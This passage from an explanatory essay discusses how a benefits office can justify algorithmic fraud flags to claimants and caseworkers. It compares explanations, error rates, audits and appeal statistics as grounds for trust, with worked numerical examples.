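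Incentives are also a problem, because L in the formula is the loss to Ms B, while Ms A bears most of the harm from a wrong flag. If the office judges caseworkers by how many cases they close, Ms B may reasonably skip even a short check. Rewording the notice won't fix that. The office has to give her time to check, and it has to count unfounded investigations when it assesses her work.

### What a justification should contain

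These results suggest that a justification should, above all, give readers facts they can check and tell them where to check them. In the notices to Ms A and Ms B, the wage figures, their dates and the request for a payslip do this. A sentence about how carefully the system works doesn't provide such facts, and neither does a longer or more elegant account of the same score.

An explanation should also include evidence for and against the decision. For jobseekers with a high rating, the employment service's explanations listed only the inputs that raised the risk, which is a poor way to help counsellors find reasons to doubt the rating. Ms B's notice could show, directly below the 25 points for the difference, that €2,800 is exactly twice €1,400.

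Caseworkers may benefit from seeing similar earlier cases and how they turned out. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports that example-based explanations led to better decisions than input-based ones, which increased overreliance. Binns and colleagues found that examples can make decisions seem less fair, so they suit Ms B's notice better than Ms A's. An office that chose explanations by their fairness ratings might therefore discard a type that helps staff judge cases.

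Partial explanations, which leave some of the work to the reader, can help too. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions in both tasks. The office could show Ms B the wage figures and ask her what might account for the difference before showing her the score.

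However, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures that forced people to think, such as a delay before the explanation appeared, reduced acceptance of correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Its participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Caseworkers who make their own judgment first may also ignore a useful score, as the Colorado child-welfare teams mostly did.

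An office that tests its notices by planting errors in sample files should also include sound flags, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected everything would get the best score. It could give caseworkers 20 files with a sound flag and 20 with a planted error. A new notice might raise the number of unsound flags they reject from 8 to 14. If they still accept 17 of the 20 sound flags, the notice has improved their judgement, but if they now accept only 11, it has mainly made them more suspicious of the program.

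### Error rates, audits and appeals

Ms A could also base her trust on evidence independent of the reasons in her letter. For example, an office can publish how often its flags prove unfounded, let independent auditors examine the program, and report what happens to appeals.

| Ground for trust | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A mistake in this particular case | How often the system is wrong; causes that the office leaves out |
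| Error rate | How often flags of this kind lead to nothing | Which flags those are; fraud in claims that nobody checked |
| Audit | Faulty data or rules; staff who accept flags too readily | Later changes; facts that only the claimant knows |
| Appeal results | Mistakes that claimants managed to prove | Mistakes that nobody challenged |

An error rate is a better ground than any explanation for trusting the program as a whole. Ms B has reason to be cautious about this flag because 150 of 200 flags were unfounded, which she could not learn from any account of how the program calculated the score. But that rate applies equally to all 200 flags, whereas the facts in the explanation let her sort them. Suppose she could see that an employer had reported exactly double the declared wage in 60 of the unfounded cases and in only one of the 50 that did contain fraud or a mistake. The chance that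 a flag is sound is 25 per cent before she looks at the wages. It falls to 1 in 61, or less than 2 per cent, if she finds a doubled wage, and rises to 49 in 139, about 35 per cent, if she doesn't.

Error rates are only as reliable as the checks used to calculate them. If investigators examine only flagged claims, the office learns how many were wrongly flagged but not how much fraud it missed. To estimate that, it would also have to check a random sample of unflagged claims. Investigators who know the score may also judge an ambiguous case more harshly, so the office should hide the score from some of them.

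Auditors can look for problems that no single reader would notice, such as a program flagging one group too often. Wan and colleagues recommend that auditors also examine what staff do with the outputs, because a program with accurate ratings can still lead to biased decisions if explanations make officials more confident about some people than others. Wan and colleagues also suggest showing decision-makers how earlier cases turned out. The employment service's counsellors never received such feedback, so they had little chance to learn whether their beliefs about graduates were right. If Ms B learned the outcome of every flag she had acted on, she would have a better basis for her confidence than whether an explanation matched her own view.

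Appeal results are the hardest to interpret because they depend on the explanations themselves. Suppose two offices each make 1,000 decisions and get 100 wrong. The first sends letters that show people the facts it used, and 60 of the people with wrong decisions appeal and win. The second sends vague letters, so only 10 do. A newspaper that compared these totals would probably recommend trusting the second office, although both offices' decisions were equally good. An authority that publishes its appeal results should therefore also have someone recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.
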